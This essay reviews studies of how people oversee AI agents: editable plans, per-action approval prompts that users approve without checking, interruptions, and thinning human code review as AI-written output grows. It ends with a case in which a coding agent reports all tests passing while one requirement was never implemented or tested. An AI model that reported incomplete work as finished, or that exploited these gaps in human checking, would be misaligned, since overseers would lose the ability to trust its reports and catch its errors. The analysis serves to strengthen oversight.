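Data analysis was an early test of editable plans because it involves many small choices that the user may never see. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Of the 301 prompts the participants wrote, 106 were attempts to steer the model, and 36 corrected an assumption it had made. The researchers then built two tools that show the model's assumptions and let the user edit them. One shows the assumptions and code one step at a time, while the other shows the assumptions for the whole task, then a plan, then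 the code.

Eighteen people tried the two new tools and an ordinary chat version. They felt significantly more in control with the tools and found it easier to intervene, correct mistakes and verify results. But they were no faster and no more successful at the tasks.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to literature research. Its agent writes a plan into the researcher's own document, with steps such as finding papers and summarising them. The researcher can rewrite or delete a step, take it over, or correct its output before the next step uses it. They can also run the steps one at a time or all at once.

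In a lab study, 16 researchers worked on questions from their own projects, using Cocoa for one task and a chat window with the same agent for another. They rated whether they could easily steer the system towards something helpful, giving Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 and chat a median of 3. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly. The steering rating measures how steering felt to the participants, not steerability as Vafa and colleagues define it.

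Participants spent 34% of the session reading output with Cocoa and 54% with chat. They spent 15% of it correcting output with Cocoa and 3% with chat. Feng and colleagues see this as a shift from passive reading to active steering. The drop in reading could also mean that people checked less, and the study didn't count errors.

Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week. In the lab, most had given the agent nearly every step, some of them to see what it could do. At home they did more of the steps themselves, especially close reading and deciding what was new in an idea.

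The clearest evidence that help from a user improves results comes from simulated users. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that browses the web, runs code and shows an editable plan before it starts. It was tested on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires this kind of work. With GPT-4o and no user, the system completed 30.3% of the tasks. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task, it completed 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks.

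Mozannar and colleagues call this a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in without being asked. But real people seldom start with a correct plan. Also, when the agents had no final answer, the simulated user supplied one, which happened in 18% of the tasks, so part of the gain may come from the user doing the work. A simulated user with a stronger model but no plan raised the rate to 42.6%.

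Twelve people used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium prices at the same time. They often edited the plans, usually to add preferences that the agent couldn't have known. Four said the agent followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it didn't take account of their changes.

### Approving single actions

Asking for consent before every click would make an agent tedious to use. Magentic-UI therefore sorts actions into three groups. It always asks before an action that developers have marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never asks before a harmless one, such as scrolling. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

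Even so, half of the 12 participants thought the system required their permission too often, since it did so for putting an item in a shopping basket. They did want to approve payments. Four participants asked for a third option besides yes and no, to redirect the agent at that point.

Programmers face many more of these requests. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for approval of each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly.

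The 97% doesn't show that by itself, because if only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. Anthropic also reports an experiment in which it paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely explanation, though some of the fall may be because people who click quickly get through more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, but even if people at work were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

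Plans may get more attention than individual commands because there are fewer of them and because they involve the user's preferences. The developer may well have an opinion on where tenants should upload their photographs, but she is unlikely to have one on repeated commands to list a folder's contents.

### Interrupting and undoing

A user who doesn't approve each action can still stop the agent when something looks wrong, but this requires watching it. One Magentic-UI participant said "watching what it's doing the whole time" defeated the purpose. Several preferred to leave tasks running in the background, and two found it hard to work out what had happened while they were away.

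Some people saw a problem and let it go. One noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that five was probably enough, which may have been a sensible choice. Another saw it taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, which was a reason to doubt the answer, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Undoing lets people correct mistakes they didn't catch in time. But changing the third of an agent's nine steps may invalidate the six that followed. Cocoa can rerun those steps, and four Magentic-UI participants asked for something similar. Cocoa replaces the old steps when it changes a plan, but some researchers wanted to keep them for reference.

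A programmer can undo an agent's edits by restoring an earlier version of a file, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through Anthropic's programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, a job of 50 actions would include 0.4 irreversible ones on average. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so most jobs would have none and a few would have many.

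### Justified trust or abandoned checking

In the same study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

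Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now monitor its work instead of approving its actions. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. On this explanation, people learn what the agent does well and focus on the rest.

The rise in interruptions is weaker support than it seems. Users who approve each action can redirect the agent by refusing one, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to checking. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction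 in about 3% of turns.

People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusual. They may have trusted the agent more from the start, or kept using it because it worked well on their kind of project. Anthropic notes that they may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that new users approve actions partly because the default setting requires it.

Well-judged trust would lead people to supervise most closely where mistakes are likely or serious, but the evidence on whether they do is discouraging. Anthropic estimates that people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. In the August figures, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some users may not have realised how much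 a rule that permits any Python program allows.

Both readings can be true of the same person. When dangerous commands are rare, reading every command may take more effort than it is worth, as the inequality for deciding when to check implies. The user is then right to trust nearly every command, but nobody is checking for the dangerous ones. The experiment with planted commands suggests that many people who were still clicking "approve" had already stopped checking, so turning off the approval requests may reduce their protection only slightly. To find out whether monitoring works better, researchers would have to plant mistakes in long automatic sessions and count how many users stopped the agent in time.

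### Code review when output doubles

An agent's programming work should be relatively easy to check. Software marks every changed line, and automated tests compare what the program does with what it should do. A developer submits changes as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before merging it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

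| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer was 2.09 times the level of early 2025, but AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and removed company-wide trends, output was 1.46 times the earlier level.

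The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. If the percentages in the table apply to the same periods, the number with written comments rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

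Studies of other projects seem to disagree about whether AI-written code gets less attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those written by people. He et al. also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on similar ones by the same developer in the same month.

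*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests both with and without traces of AI. A comparison within the same month can't detect a decline that affects all code. Reviewers who have more to read may give less attention to everything, including code that a colleague wrote by hand.

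### What flat revert rates show

At the company He and colleagues studied, the merge rate changed little, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden rise in faults obvious enough that someone quickly removed the code, but they are much weaker evidence about whether reviewers were catching errors.

As in the calculation for clinicians' drafts, let *q* be the share of changes with a fault and *r* the share of those faults that review catches. If *v* is the share of the remaining faults that lead someone to revert the change, then:

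share reverted = *q* × (1 − *r*) × *v*

Suppose 10% of changes have a fault, review catches 60% of them, and people later revert half of the rest. The revert rate is 2%, and 4% of changes reach users with a fault. If review later catches only 20%, and busier people revert only a quarter of the rest, the revert rate is still 2%, but 8% of changes reach users with a fault. The revert rate would also be 2% if review caught only 20% but the model made half as many mistakes and people still reverted half of the rest. Users would then be no worse off than at first, because 4% of changes would reach them with a fault.

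Programmers can also repair a fault without reverting the change. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but a fault can take longer to appear, and somebody else may fix it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain.

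### Twelve files and a missing test

The developer at the housing charity gives her agent four requirements. It edits twelve files, adds tests and reports that every test passes.

| Requirement | Is there a test? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept up to five photographs | Yes | Passes |
| Refuse files over 10 MB | Yes | Passes |
| Send the photographs to the landlord with the report | Yes | Passes |
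| Delete the photographs if the tenant withdraws the report | No | Unknown |

The agent never wrote code to delete the photographs, so when a tenant withdraws a report, it disappears from the website but the photographs of her bedroom stay on the charity's server.

Approving every action wouldn't have helped, because each edit and command was harmless. Nothing in the running record looked wrong enough to interrupt the agent. A reviewer could also read every marked change in the twelve edited files and find nothing wrong, because the code for withdrawing a report is in a thirteenth file, which the agent didn't touch. The missing deletion wouldn't show up in the revert rate until somebody discovered the photographs, perhaps years later.

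The developer could have caught the omission most easily in the plan, where no step mentioned withdrawal. Comparing four requirements with a plan of five or six steps takes a minute. If she had missed it there, she could have checked after the work which test covered each requirement, since even a high number of passing tests doesn't show that every requirement was tested.

The developer would also have to read the test. If the agent had misunderstood the requirement, it might have written a test that withdraws a report and checks that the photographs no longer appear on the page. That test would pass even if the files were still on the server. A better test would check for the files themselves, and she should run it before the agent writes the deletion code, to confirm that it fails.
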